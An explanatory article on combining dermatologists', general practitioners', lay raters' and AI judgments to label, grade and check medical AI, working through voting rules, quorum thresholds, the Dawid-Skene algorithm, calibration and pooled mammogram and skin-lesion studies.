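# Combining expert and lay judgments to oversee medical AI

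## What human judgment does in overseeing medical AI

Medical AI systems take in scans, skin photographs or descriptions of symptoms and return a diagnosis, a probability or a piece of advice. People oversee them by supplying judgments. Developers train the systems on cases that people have diagnosed, researchers grade the outputs against people's answers, and clinicians decide whether to act on the result. These people often disagree. One response is pooling, which combines independent judgments into a single decision by a fixed rule.

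In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a woman of fifty has a brown patch on her calf, about six millimetres across, that has darkened over the summer. A dermatologist examines it through a dermatoscope, a lit magnifier for skin, and judges it a harmless mole. Her general practitioner suspects melanoma, a skin cancer that can spread and kill, and wants the patch removed. After a short tutorial, twenty people with no medical training look at a photograph of the patch; twelve call it harmless and eight call it cancer. An AI system gives a 70% probability of melanoma.

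The result of a vote depends on the voting rule. If the crowd gets one vote, the result is a two-to-two tie. If every member of the crowd and the AI each get a vote, "harmless" wins by thirteen to ten, and under a majority rule the woman goes home. A quorum rule flags a case once the share of raters flagging it reaches a set threshold, and a threshold of 40% would send her for a biopsy.

Which of these raters (anyone who supplies such a judgment) should give the feedback that developers use to train the AI or grade its outputs? Somebody has to count how often each rater is right before assuming it should be the dermatologist, the obvious choice. When is a pooled judgment more accurate than that of the best individual, meaning the rater who does best on cases with known answers? And what should happen when raters disagree about a rare and serious disease, where the minority in a thirteen-to-ten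 vote may have spotted a cancer?

### Labelling, grading and checking

Human judgment first enters when people label the training cases. An image classifier learns from pictures paired with diagnoses, and training adjusts the program until its outputs match those diagnoses. If one melanoma is mislabelled as a mole by accident, the damage is small, because similar melanomas with the correct label outweigh it. Errors that all the labellers tend to make are much worse. If dermatologists tend to miss pale melanomas, a model trained on their labels will miss them too, in every clinic that runs the software. Testing may not expose the problem if the same people labelled the test cases, because those labels will contain the same errors. Mistakes that raters tend to make on the same cases are called correlated errors, and they are also the main risk in pooling judgments.

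Once a system produces outputs, people grade them. A grader can compare a diagnosis from a skin photograph with the accepted answer, but a paragraph of medical advice may have no single accepted answer, so the grader has to judge its quality. The effect of a wrong grade depends on how the grade is used. If it only counts towards a test score, a hospital may buy the worse of two products. If developers use the grades in further training, as they commonly do with language models, the system shifts towards whatever the graders rewarded. It then gives fewer correct melanoma warnings if graders marked them down, and more fluent but mistaken answers if graders failed to spot the mistakes.

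People last check a medical AI's output when it is in use, and an error at that point affects one patient, as a missed cancer or a needless scar. Developers also draw training sets from hospital records, so a doctor's wrong override may become a training label some years later. Decent evidence on how people handle AI advice comes from *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), which analysed ten datasets containing more than 41,000 human judgments made with and without such advice. People who started with a wrong answer switched to the AI's correct one only 34% of the time, while people who started with the right answer kept it in 80% of cases when the AI was wrong.

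Those two situations made up about 21% and 13% of all cases. So in a hundred decisions, people kept about fourteen errors that the AI's advice would have corrected and adopted about three that the AI introduced. Only four of the ten datasets are medical (two on skin lesions, two on colonoscopy), and the others range from beer reviews to deepfakes, so the 34% figure describes people in general more than doctors. Berger and colleagues also warn that people who work with AI advice for a long time may lose the skill they need to check it.

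The European Union's AI Act makes this last check a legal duty for high-risk systems, which by default include most medical AI. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires that the people who oversee a system can understand its limits, interpret its output, override or stop it, and stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it. For most AI-enabled medical devices, the duty applies from 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Arthur Cox in *Medtech Regulatory and Compliance*. The EU could first adopt a separate proposal from December 2025 that would lift the high-risk requirements from medical AI, as Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center explains in *Simplification or Back to Square One?*.

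### Measuring accuracy

Researchers need cases with a known answer to find out whether the dermatologist, the crowd or the AI judges brown patches best. A study's reference standard is the answer it treats as true. Suppose a rater looks at 1,000 lesions, and biopsies (tissue samples examined under a microscope) show that 50 are melanomas.

| | Melanoma | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater flags the lesion | 40 | 95 | 135 |
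| Rater clears the lesion | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the rater flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of healthy cases that the rater clears, here 855 of 950, or 90%. Prevalence is the share of all cases that are diseased, here 5%. Raising sensitivity usually lowers specificity, and vice versa. A general practitioner who sends every doubtful mole for removal will have high sensitivity and poor specificity, but may be no better or worse at telling diseased moles from healthy ones than a colleague who sends few. Readers therefore learn very little from a study that reports only one of these two rates.

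Plain accuracy is a poor guide when disease is rare. The rater in the table correctly classifies 895 of 1,000 lesions (89.5%), but someone who called every lesion benign without looking would correctly classify 950 (95%). Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the accuracy for each diagnosis, which gives the rater 85% and the person who didn't look 50%. With seven possible diagnoses, it averages seven accuracies, so a cancer that makes up 1% of the images counts as much as moles, which make up most of them.

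Balanced accuracy, however, weights errors according to the mix of cases in the dataset, not anyone's considered view of how bad it is to miss a melanoma. The table has nineteen harmless lesions for every melanoma, so catching one more melanoma raises the score as much as avoiding nineteen false alarms. A different mix of cases would change that ratio.

The share of flags that are correct also depends on prevalence. In the table, 40 of the 135 flagged lesions are melanomas, or about 30%. If the same rater, with the same sensitivity and specificity, assessed a population with five melanomas per thousand lesions, the rater would flag four melanomas and about a hundred harmless lesions per thousand, so under 4% of the flags would be correct. Researchers often use test sets with far more disease than a clinic would see, because otherwise they would need enormous numbers of cases. Sensitivity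 and specificity carry over from such a set to the clinic better than the share of correct flags does, but only roughly, because raters tend to miss more cases when the disease is rare.

### Biopsy, follow-up and consensus

All of these figures inherit the faults of the reference standard. A biopsy is a strong one because it brings in information that none of the raters had: they saw the surface of the patch, and the pathologist sees its cells. Follow-up over time does something similar. A mole that has not changed after years of observation was very probably harmless, and a breast cancer that appears between two screening rounds may reveal something that the earlier readers overlooked. (Raters of medical images are also called readers.)

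Expert consensus adds no new information. The dermatologists on a panel look at the same photograph as the raters, and researchers treat the panel's agreed answer as correct. If the photograph misleads one dermatologist, it may well mislead the others, in which case they agree on a mistake. Suppose, in the example above, that a panel had supplied the answers and had missed ten of the fifty melanomas. An AI system that found all fifty would be marked as raising ten false alarms. A rater who missed exactly the same ten would score 100% for sensitivity. No system can therefore show that it is better than the panel, and the scoring favours raters who think like the panel. This nearly invalidates consensus as a standard for studies that ask whether a crowd or an AI can beat specialists.

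A panel's consensus is also stronger evidence when each member writes down an answer before comparing notes. If three doctors decide together and one of them is the head of department, the other two may defer to that person, so that the consensus reflects only one doctor's judgment.

Biopsy is also an imperfect standard. Pathologists disagree about borderline pigmented lesions, so some of the "true" diagnoses in a skin dataset are also human judgments, though made with a better view of the lesion. Doctors also biopsy only lesions that somebody already found suspicious, so a dataset built only from biopsied lesions leaves out the melanomas that nobody suspected. This can make raters look more sensitive than they are. Follow-up finds some of these missed melanomas, but it is slow and loses patients who move away or stop attending.

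For many tasks that AI systems now do, however, the only standard is consensus among graders. No tissue sample can settle whether a chatbot gave a worried parent good advice about a fever. A high score on such a task should therefore be taken as agreement with a particular set of doctors.

### Who the raters are

A specialist, a general practitioner and lay raters, who have no medical training, judged the woman's patch. A non-expert is any rater who is not a specialist in the task at hand, so the general practitioner and the lay raters are both non-experts, as a medical student would be. A radiologist, though a specialist in chest X-rays, is a non-expert when judging a mole.

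Published studies define "expert" and "non-expert" inconsistently. *Collective intelligence in medical decision-making* (Radcliffe, Lyson and colleagues, 2019) reviewed fifteen studies that combined the opinions of two or more "medical experts", counting trainees as experts. In two of those studies, all the experts were medical students. In the colonoscopy data that Berger and colleagues used, by contrast, experts had at least five years' experience of the procedure, so a doctor with four years counted as a non-expert. The same student could therefore be an expert in one study and part of a non-expert crowd in another. When a paper reports that non-experts matched experts, the meaning of that result depends on who the participants were. If a crowd of junior doctors equals its seniors, the extra years of experience add little on that task. It would be far more surprising if a crowd of lay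 raters equalled specialists, but the review provides no evidence on this because it included no study that used lay people's input.

Their review also shows that "collective intelligence" covers different methods. In eight of the fifteen studies, participants discussed the case as a group; in six they judged it separately, and one study compared the two approaches. Only separate judgments can be pooled in the strict sense, because people who have heard each other's views no longer judge independently. Radcliffe and colleagues also deliberately excluded scans and tissue slides. They argue that spotting a finding in an image differs from a diagnosis that a doctor assembles over time from history, symptoms and test results, and they object to treating success with images as proof for the whole of medicine. Their objection seems right, since a result about photographs of moles applies to the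 photograph of the patch, but less surely to the consultation in which the woman mentions that it has darkened.

### Why specialists alone do not suffice

Specialists are scarce, and their time is expensive. If three dermatologists each spend thirty seconds on each of 100,000 photographs, they need 2,500 hours in total, which is more than a full working year for one person, and their patients wait in the meantime. Specialists can also be wrong or inconsistent. Two dermatologists can read the same photograph differently, and the same dermatologist may read it differently a few months later.

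AI now matches or beats doctors on many diagnostic tests, which makes it harder for them to oversee. Berger and colleagues still want people in the loop, partly because the law can hold a doctor accountable but not an algorithm. However, a doctor's disagreement with the AI is now weaker evidence that the AI is wrong. Suppose a dermatologist correctly judges whether a lesion is melanoma 80% of the time, an AI system does so 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 26 of every 100 lesions, and the AI will be right on 18 of those and the dermatologist on 8.

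Always siding with the dermatologist loses the 18 cases that only the AI got right, and always siding with the AI loses the 8 that only she got right. She cannot easily tell the two groups apart by reconsidering her opinion, because she was presumably fairly convinced of it in both. Another judgment, from a second dermatologist, the general practitioner or the crowd, could help separate them, as long as it does not simply repeat the mistakes of the earlier ones.

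## The mathematics of pooling judgments

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, calculated how often a jury that votes by majority reaches the right verdict. The same calculation applies to raters who must say whether a lesion is melanoma or harmless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out his assumptions. Each case has two possible answers, one of them correct, and every rater has the same probability, above one half, of choosing the correct one. The raters' errors are independent, so learning that one rater got a case wrong gives no clue about whether another did. Under these assumptions, the majority vote of an odd-numbered group becomes more accurate with every two raters added, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows.

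If three raters are each right 80% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.384, because any of the three could be the one who errs. The majority is right in both cases, so its accuracy is 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896. Five such raters reach 0.942, and thirteen exceed 0.99 (Grofman, Owen and Feld, 1983, *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth*). For N raters who are each right with probability p, the majority's accuracy is the sum of C(N, h) × pʰ × (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ʰ for every h from the smallest majority up to N, where C(N, h) is the number of ways to choose h raters out of N.

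By the same arithmetic, a majority vote among raters who are usually wrong is less accurate than a single rater. If each of three raters is right 40% of the time, their majority is right 35% of the time, and adding more such raters lowers that figure towards zero.

### Beating the best individual

Real groups are unequal. Suppose a dermatologist with accuracy p₁ votes alongside two less accurate raters, each with accuracy p, and all three err independently. The vote changes her decision only when both of the others disagree with her. That helps when she is wrong and they are both right, which has probability (1 − p₁) × p². It does harm when she is right and they are both wrong, which has probability p₁ × (1 − p)². The majority beats her if the gain exceeds the harm, and rearranging that condition gives

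p₁/(1 − p₁) < (p/(1 − p))²

The left side is the odds that she is right, and the right side is the square of the odds for either of the others.

An expert who is right 90% of the time has odds of 9 to 1. Raters with an accuracy of 0.6 have odds of 1.5, and the square of that is 2.25, well below 9. Out of a hundred cases, two such raters would correct 3.6 of the expert's errors and overrule 14.4 of her correct answers. The majority's accuracy would be 0.792, so she should decide alone. Raters with an accuracy of 0.75 have odds of 3, and the square of that is 9. Adding two of them would leave accuracy unchanged for an expert at 0.9 and raise it for any less accurate expert. With a dermatologist at 0.85, the majority's accuracy would be 0.881, a gain of about three percentage points.

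This comparison assumes that someone has identified the best rater. Pooling is useful partly because it reduces the risk of relying on a worse one. If a clinic has one rater with an accuracy of 0.9 and two with 0.6 but can't tell which is which, picking one at random gives an average accuracy of 0.7, compared with 0.792 for a majority vote.

In *Are Two Better than One?*, Ben-Yashar and Nitzan extend the condition to larger groups and to added raters of unequal skill. They prove that adding two raters to an odd-numbered group makes its majority vote more accurate whenever the product of the new raters' odds of being right exceeds the odds of the group's best member. For example, three raters, each with accuracy 0.7, have a majority accuracy of 0.784. Adding raters at 0.6 and 0.65 raises this to 0.796, even though both are less accurate than the original three.

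A larger group is more likely to include somebody outstanding, so its majority does not necessarily become more likely to beat its best member. Grofman and colleagues compared the majority with the best member, assuming that abilities follow a bell curve. When average accuracy was between 0.59 and 0.77, the majority was more likely to be right only in groups of about eleven or fewer. They add that this result needs qualifications, and it depends heavily on how widely abilities vary.

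### Weighting the votes

A group can give more weight to the votes of more accurate raters. If a rater with accuracy p calls a lesion melanoma, the odds of melanoma are multiplied by p/(1 − p). When errors are independent, the factors from different raters multiply. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each vote gets a weight of log(p/(1 − p)) and the side with the larger total wins. *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (Nitzan and Paroush, 1982) and *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (Shapley and Grofman, 1984) showed that no other rule is right more often when errors are independent and both answers are equally likely at the outset.

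| Accuracy | Odds of being right | Weight (natural log) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 1.2 | 0.20 |
| 0.60 | 1.5 | 0.41 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 1.10 |
| 0.80 | 4 | 1.39 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 2.20 |
| 0.95 | 19 | 2.94 |

A rater's weight depends only on that rater's own accuracy, but the influence it gives them depends on who else is in the group. Shapley and Grofman consider two raters with an accuracy of 0.9 and three with an accuracy of 0.6. Either of the stronger raters alone scores 0.900, a simple majority scores 0.877, and the weighted vote scores 0.927. Under the weighted vote, the two strong raters decide the case when they agree, and the majority of the three weak raters decides it when they don't. Weak raters can therefore help a group do better than its best member, even where an equal vote would do worse.

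The weights also determine how many lay votes it takes to overrule a specialist. Suppose a dermatologist with an accuracy of 0.9 calls a lesion harmless and several lay raters with an accuracy of 0.6 all call it melanoma. Five lay votes give odds of 1.5⁵, or 7.6, for melanoma, which is less than the dermatologist's odds of 9 against it. Six give 11.4, so the chance of melanoma is 11.4/(11.4 + 9), or 56%, and the optimal answer is melanoma. If the lay raters disagree, only the margin counts, so thirteen votes against seven carry the same weight as six against none.

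That 56% is based on a 50% chance of melanoma before anyone looked at the lesion. If only 5% of lesions are melanomas, the starting odds are 19 to 1 against, and six lay votes against one dermatologist leave the probability at about 6%. This prevalence has the same effect on the result as an extra "harmless" vote from someone who is 95% accurate.

For the woman with the brown patch, suppose that the dermatologist's accuracy is 0.9, the general practitioner's 0.75 and each lay rater's 0.6, and that the odds start even. The dermatologist and the crowd's margin of four votes favour "harmless" by 9 × 1.5⁴, or about 46. The general practitioner and the AI's 70% probability, taken at face value, favour melanoma by 3 × 7/3, or 7. The combined odds are therefore about 6.5 to 1 in favour of "harmless", which leaves a 13% chance of melanoma. Whether that justifies a biopsy depends on how much harm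 a missed melanoma would do, which the votes don't measure.

### Errors that raters share

The six lay raters outweighed the dermatologist only because their errors were independent, which is a strong assumption for people looking at the same photograph. Keeping the raters in separate rooms does not guarantee independence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that people who never influence each other still make correlated errors if a common cause, such as shared evidence or shared training, affects them all. Twenty lay raters who took the same tutorial and are looking at the same badly lit picture share both training and evidence.

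Suppose that five photographs in six are fair and lay raters judge them correctly 65% of the time, while the sixth is misleading and they judge it correctly only 35% of the time. Their average accuracy is 60%. The majority of 101 such raters would be right about 83% of the time, because it would get nearly all the fair photographs right and nearly all the misleading ones wrong. A million raters would do no better. If the raters' errors were independent, the majority of 101 with the same average accuracy would be right about 98% of the time. According to the encyclopedia, the accuracy of a very large crowd approaches the proportion of cases in which the shared evidence favors the correct answer, plus half of any cases in which it favors neither answer.

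Unanimous agreement is also much weaker evidence in this crowd. Six lay raters who all call a lesion melanoma now give odds of about 4.5, down from 11.4. Adding more raters who agree never raises the odds above 5, because there is always a one-in-six chance that the photograph is misleading all of them. The dermatologist's odds are 9, so no number of lay raters can outweigh her judgment if her errors are unrelated to theirs.

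According to a formula in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, J judges whose errors have a correlation of ρ between any two of them are roughly equivalent to J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent judges. At a correlation of 0.2, twenty judges are equivalent to about four independent ones, and no group, however large, is equivalent to more than 1/ρ, which is five. The formula applies to averages of numerical estimates, such as probabilities, and is only a guide for yes-or-no votes.

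Even modest copying can similarly remove all the benefit of adding people to a crowd. Grofman and colleagues describe a crowd in which everyone, including an opinion leader, has an accuracy of 0.6, and each member copies the leader 20% of the time. When the leader is wrong, only 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% of the others vote correctly, so the majority of a large crowd is wrong too. The crowd's accuracy therefore stays at 0.6, however many people join. An AI's answer displayed on every rater's screen could easily have the same effect as the leader's vote.

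Shapley and Grofman suggest a remedy that suits mixed panels of doctors and lay people. Raters who are likely to share errors form a bloc, which settles on one answer, and that answer is weighted by how accurate the bloc as a whole has been. The lay crowd above would then cast a single vote with an accuracy of 83%, or odds of 5. That is too little to overrule the dermatologist, but if a general practitioner with an accuracy of 75% agrees with the crowd, their combined odds are 15, which is enough. Adding a different kind of evidence helps more here than adding another thousand lay raters, who would join the same bloc.

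### Quorum rules

A single accuracy figure also hides any difference between sensitivity and specificity. *Quorums enable optimal pooling of independent judgements in biological systems* (Marshall, Kurvers and colleagues, 2019) shows that Condorcet's theorem often fails when the two differ, and that changing the voting threshold corrects this.

Suppose cautious lay raters flag 40% of melanomas and 10% of harmless lesions. In a large crowd of them, close to 40% will flag a given melanoma and close to 10% a given harmless lesion. Both shares are below one half, so a majority rule clears every lesion, including the melanomas. A quorum of 25% separates melanomas from harmless lesions almost perfectly. The threshold therefore has to lie between the raters' false positive rate (the share of healthy cases they flag, or one minus specificity) and their true positive rate (sensitivity). A majority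 rule works in large groups only when one half falls within that range.

Small crowds benefit too. If twenty of these raters err independently and the group flags a lesion whenever at least five of them do, it catches 95% of melanomas and clears 96% of harmless lesions. A majority rule would catch 13% of melanomas. A well-chosen quorum improves both sensitivity and specificity, which usually trade off against each other. *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making* (Wolf, Krause and colleagues, 2015) reports this improvement for radiologists' pooled judgments.

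The meaning of a split vote depends on where the raters set their threshold. Eight of the twenty lay raters called the woman's patch cancer. If they are the cautious raters just described, eight flags are about what a melanoma would produce, and the vote favours melanoma by roughly 500 to 1 even though most of them said "harmless". If they instead flag 75% of melanomas and 45% of harmless lesions, the same eight flags favour "harmless" by about 200 to 1. (Both figures assume independence and would be much smaller without it.) A vote count is hard to interpret until someone has measured how often those raters flag diseased and healthy cases.

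Marshall and colleagues recommend a quorum below one half when the disease is rare or false alarms are worse than misses, and above one half when the disease is common or misses are worse. This counterintuitive advice follows from their assumption that raters already allow for rarity and harm in their own judgments. If false alarms are worse, each rater flags only blatant cases, so the quorum must be low enough for those few flags to reach it. In one of their simulations, which treated a false alarm as ten times as bad as a miss, a quorum of 3.5% worked. If raters instead report only what they think is most likely, the quorum has to allow for rarity and harm.

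### The Dawid-Skene algorithm

Setting weights or a quorum requires knowing how accurate the raters are. Researchers can count raters' errors against biopsy results where these exist. For cases without biopsies, Grofman and colleagues show that a true-false exam can be marked without an answer key. If errors are independent, people who agree with the majority more often tend to be more accurate, so agreement can serve as a proxy for accuracy. Dawid and Skene (1979) had already published a fuller method, designed for patient records whose true entries were unknown, in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* presents software for this method and applies it to anaesthetists rating patients' health and dentists examining teeth.

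The algorithm estimates the answers and the raters' accuracy together by alternating between the two. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives formulas for both steps, and a small table is enough to work through them. In it, four raters judge six lesions as melanoma (M) or harmless (H).

| Lesion | A | B | C | D | Share of votes for melanoma | Probability after one round |
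|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | M | M | M | M | 100% | 99.7% |
| 2 | M | M | M | H | 75% | 98.7% |
| 3 | H | H | H | H | 0% | 0.2% |
| 4 | H | H | H | M | 25% | 0.9% |
| 5 | M | M | H | H | 50% | 72% |
| 6 | H | H | H | H | 0% | 0.2% |

The algorithm usually starts by treating the vote shares as provisional probabilities. Lesion 2 counts as three quarters of a melanoma and one quarter of a harmless lesion. The shares in the table add up to 2.5 melanomas and 3.5 harmless lesions.

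It then estimates every rater's sensitivity and specificity against these provisional answers. Rater A flagged lesions 1, 2 and 5, which account for 1 + 0.75 + 0.5 = 2.25 of the 2.5 melanomas, so A's estimated sensitivity is 90%. A's estimated specificity is 79%, and B has the same estimates because B voted as A did. C's estimated sensitivity is 70% and specificity 93%. D, who disagreed with all the other raters on two lesions, has an estimated sensitivity of 50% and specificity of 79%.

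Next, it uses these estimates to recalculate the probability of melanoma for each lesion. The vote on lesion 5 was tied, with A and B flagging it and C and D clearing it. If the lesion is melanoma, the chance of this pattern is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.12. If it is harmless, the chance is 0.21 × 0.21 × 0.93 × 0.79, or 0.03. Combined with the estimated prevalence of 2.5 in 6, these figures give a 72% probability of melanoma. The result favours A and B's judgment mainly because D's record on the other lesions gives D's vote little weight.

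The algorithm repeats the two calculations until the numbers stop changing. A second round brings the estimate for lesion 5 to 96%, and further rounds bring it close to 100%.

The Dawid-Skene model can recover more correct answers than a majority vote, especially when raters make different kinds of errors on different kinds of cases. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) tested it on simulated raters whose error rates depended on the true answer. With three raters per item, a majority vote recovered 79.4% of the labels and Dawid-Skene recovered 88.1%. The gap was about three percentage points when error rates didn't depend on the true answer and no rater was worse than chance. Although the study concerned retail products, its results may be relevant to skin lesions, because raters who reliably clear moles but miss melanomas also make errors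 that depend on the true answer.

However, votes alone cannot show whether raters are usually right or usually wrong. Four raters who are usually right produce the same table of votes as four who are usually wrong about lesions with the opposite diagnoses. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) notes that someone must therefore specify at least one rater as informative. Starting from the vote shares does this implicitly, because it relies on the majority being right more often than not.

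### When the algorithm marks down the expert

Suppose a dermatologist and three lay raters judge six lesions. All four correctly identify two dark melanomas and two ordinary moles. The last two lesions are pale melanomas. The dermatologist flags both, but all three lay raters clear them because their tutorial showed only dark melanomas.

The vote share for each pale melanoma is 25%, so in the first round the algorithm estimates the dermatologist's specificity at 57%, the lay raters' sensitivity at 80% and their specificity at 100%. With those estimates, the probability that a pale lesion is melanoma drops to 1.3%, and after another round it is practically zero. The algorithm ends up rating the three lay raters as perfect and the dermatologist, who got all six lesions right, as raising a false alarm on half of all harmless lesions. If a hospital used these estimates to weight votes on new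 cases, her warnings would count for less, even on pale melanomas, which the lay raters miss.

This happens because the algorithm counts the three lay votes as three separate pieces of evidence. Developers who use several AI models as raters face the same problem. *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (2026) notes that inference on the Dawid-Skene model is provably optimal for independent raters, but that AI agents built on the same underlying model make correlated errors by construction. In an example from *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026), two of three AI raters share much of their training data. Assuming independence there gives the opposite answer from the correct calculation, even when every rater's true error rates are used.

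Cases with known answers let researchers weight the dermatologist's vote by her accuracy. Suppose all four raters also judge forty biopsied lesions, made up of ten dark melanomas, ten pale melanomas and twenty harmless moles. The dermatologist gets eighteen of the melanomas and eighteen of the moles right. Each lay rater finds only the ten dark melanomas and clears eighteen moles. Sensitivity is therefore 90% for her and 50% for each lay rater, and specificity is 90% for all four. Suppose she then flags a new lesion and the other three clear it. If the raters' errors are independent, the probability of these votes is 0.9 × 0.5³ for a melanoma and 0.1 × 0.9³ for a harmless mole. If the two were equally likely before the votes, melanoma is now 61% likely. If the lay raters always vote together and the researchers therefore count them as a single vote, the probability rises to 83%.

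The known cases must include the kind that misleads the crowd. A set of forty biopsied lesions with no pale melanomas would have made the lay raters' sensitivity look excellent and left the error uncorrected. One such case is not enough either. If the researchers had biopsied just one of the two pale melanomas in the six-lesion table and set its answer to the biopsy result, the algorithm would have given the other only about a 15% probability of being melanoma. Since nobody knows in advance which cases will mislead everyone, the safest choice is probably to biopsy or follow up a random sample, along with extra cases where the specialist and the crowd disagree.

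### How far to trust the probabilities

Pooling algorithms usually return a probability as well as an answer. These probabilities are calibrated if, for example, answers given at 80% are right 80% of the time. Singer, Arab and colleagues (2026), in *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators*, tested the calibration of such algorithms on 39 sets of human judgments from tasks such as labelling images and spotting toxic comments. Majority voting was underconfident and Dawid-Skene was overconfident. The gap between confidence and accuracy averaged 12.0 percentage points for majority voting and 13.6 for Dawid-Skene.

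The lesions illustrate both errors. When twelve of twenty independent raters, each right 60% of the time, say "harmless", the vote share is 60%, but the probability that they are right is 84% if the odds start even. A vote share therefore understates the strength of many independent opinions. Dawid-Skene can overstate certainty, as when it turned a two-two tie into near-certainty using data from only six lesions. It does not account for uncertainty in its estimates of the raters' accuracy, and any correlation between the raters adds to the false confidence.

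Singer and colleagues also tried a standard correction, temperature scaling. It raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 100%, with T chosen to fit a set of cases with known answers. With T = 2, 96% becomes 83%. The correction cut Dawid-Skene's average gap to 5.9 points but barely helped majority voting, whose gap was still 10.6 points. Averaging the majority and Dawid-Skene probabilities before rescaling reduced majority voting's gap to 8.5 points.

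Rescaling Dawid-Skene's output never changes which answer ranks highest. It would lower the algorithm's confidence that the pale melanomas are harmless, perhaps enough to send them for a second look, but the diagnosis would still be wrong. Singer and colleagues' theory also assumes independent raters, and they leave open what happens when raters are not independent.

### Stopping once enough opinions are in

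A calibrated probability can also save specialists' time. If two independent raters are each right 80% of the time and both diagnoses are equally likely beforehand, an answer they agree on is 94% likely to be correct. A clinic that requires 90% can accept that answer without asking anyone else. The raters agree on 68 of every 100 lesions. On the other 32, their judgments cancel out, and the clinic asks another person.

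*Optimizing Resources for On-the-Fly Label Estimation with Multiple Unknown Medical Experts* (Bary, Godelaine and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to screening programmes, where cases arrive continuously and nobody has measured the raters' reliability beforehand. The procedure collects answers from two raters, weights them by each rater's estimated reliability, and adds another rater whenever confidence in the combined answer falls below a set threshold. After each case, it updates the reliability estimates using the same kind of alternating estimation as Dawid-Skene. It needs many raters at first, and fewer once the estimates settle.

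The procedure needed up to 50% fewer opinions than one that consulted a fixed number of raters per case. To reach 88% accuracy in classifying tweets about the weather, it used six raters on average, while the fixed procedure used twelve. The "experts" were online crowd workers for the tweets and for a set of music clips, and six neural networks for images of brain tumours; no clinicians took part. The saving would probably carry over to doctors in some form, since easy cases need fewer opinions whoever gives them, but its size is unknown until someone tests the procedure with doctors.

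Shared errors are more dangerous when the system stops collecting opinions at a confidence threshold than when it uses a fixed panel, because cases that mislead raters in the same way look easy and receive the fewest opinions. If the first two raters both overlook a pale melanoma, their agreement pushes confidence past the threshold, and a third rater who might have caught it never sees the picture.

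*JABER* (2026), a method for checking labels supplied by AI and human raters, accounts for two explanations when raters agree. The label may be correct, or the raters may share a bias. The method updates the probability of both explanations as new judgments arrive. The choice of raters also matters, because agreement between a dermatologist and a lay rater is a better reason to stop collecting judgments than agreement between two lay raters who have just taken the same tutorial.

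## Radiologists, dermatologists and other doctors pooled after the fact

Most studies that pool doctors' diagnoses never bring the doctors together. Each doctor judges the same set of cases alone, often for some other research project. A computer program later picks a few doctors at random to form a "virtual group", applies a voting rule to their answers on every case, and scores the result against the reference standard. It repeats this with other random groups, up to several thousand times.

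The design is cheap and guarantees that group members did not influence one another. It also lets researchers try several rules and group sizes on the same judgments, which would be very hard to arrange with real patients.

### Mammograms

*Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making* applied this design to mammograms, which are X-rays of the breast. It used 16,813 readings that 101 American radiologists had made of 182 screening mammograms, or about 92 per mammogram. In each reading, the radiologist decided whether to recall the woman for further tests. On average, the radiologists recalled 76.2% of the women who had cancer and 33.6% of those who did not.

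Wolf and colleagues drew groups of up to fifteen radiologists and compared three rules for combining their judgments. The majority rule needs no information about the radiologists. For the quorum rule, they used a random half of the mammograms to measure the group's average true and false positive rates, set the threshold halfway between them, and scored the group on the other half. The weighted quorum rule also gave each radiologist a weight based on the log-odds of being right. They repeated the procedure 2,500 times for each rule and group size.

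On average, groups using any of the three rules caught more cancers and raised fewer false alarms than their best member. The weighted quorum was slightly more accurate overall than the plain quorum, which was more accurate than the majority rule. But the majority rule caught the most cancers. For the average radiologist in this dataset, the halfway point was about 55%, so the quorum rules tended to require more votes for a recall than the majority rule did.

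Changing the quorum shifts the balance between the two goals. The table gives the results for five readers when Wolf and colleagues tuned the quorum for each goal. For comparison, the last row gives the calculated result of a simple majority vote if the five readers' errors had been independent.

| | Cancers caught | Healthy women recalled |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist, on average | 76.2% | 33.6% |
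| Five, tuned to catch more cancers | 86.1% | about 34% |
| Five, tuned to reduce false alarms | about 76% | 22.6% |
| Five with independent errors | 90.9% | 21.4% |

If the radiologists' errors had been independent, pooling five readers would have raised sensitivity by about fifteen points and cut false alarms by about twelve points at the same time. In practice, pooling either raised sensitivity by ten points or cut false alarms by eleven. Much of the shortfall must come from mammograms that mislead many radiologists in the same way. These shared errors also help explain why the benefit levelled off at around nine readers.

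Nine readings per mammogram would be very expensive. Wolf and colleagues suggest that two radiologists read each mammogram first and that a larger group votes only if the two disagree. At the error rates above, and with 17% of the women having cancer, two independent readers would disagree on about 43% of mammograms. Adding three readers only for those mammograms would require an average of about 3.3 readings per mammogram instead of five. The real average would be lower, because radiologists who share errors agree more often.

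### Skin lesions and the best member

In a second 2015 study, on skin cancer, the same research team used 16,029 diagnoses that more than a hundred dermatologists and other medical professionals had made from images of skin lesions. Pooling three opinions was enough to beat the best individual, and the gains levelled off at about ten opinions, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Combining Dermatologists’ Opinions Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Skin Cancer*.

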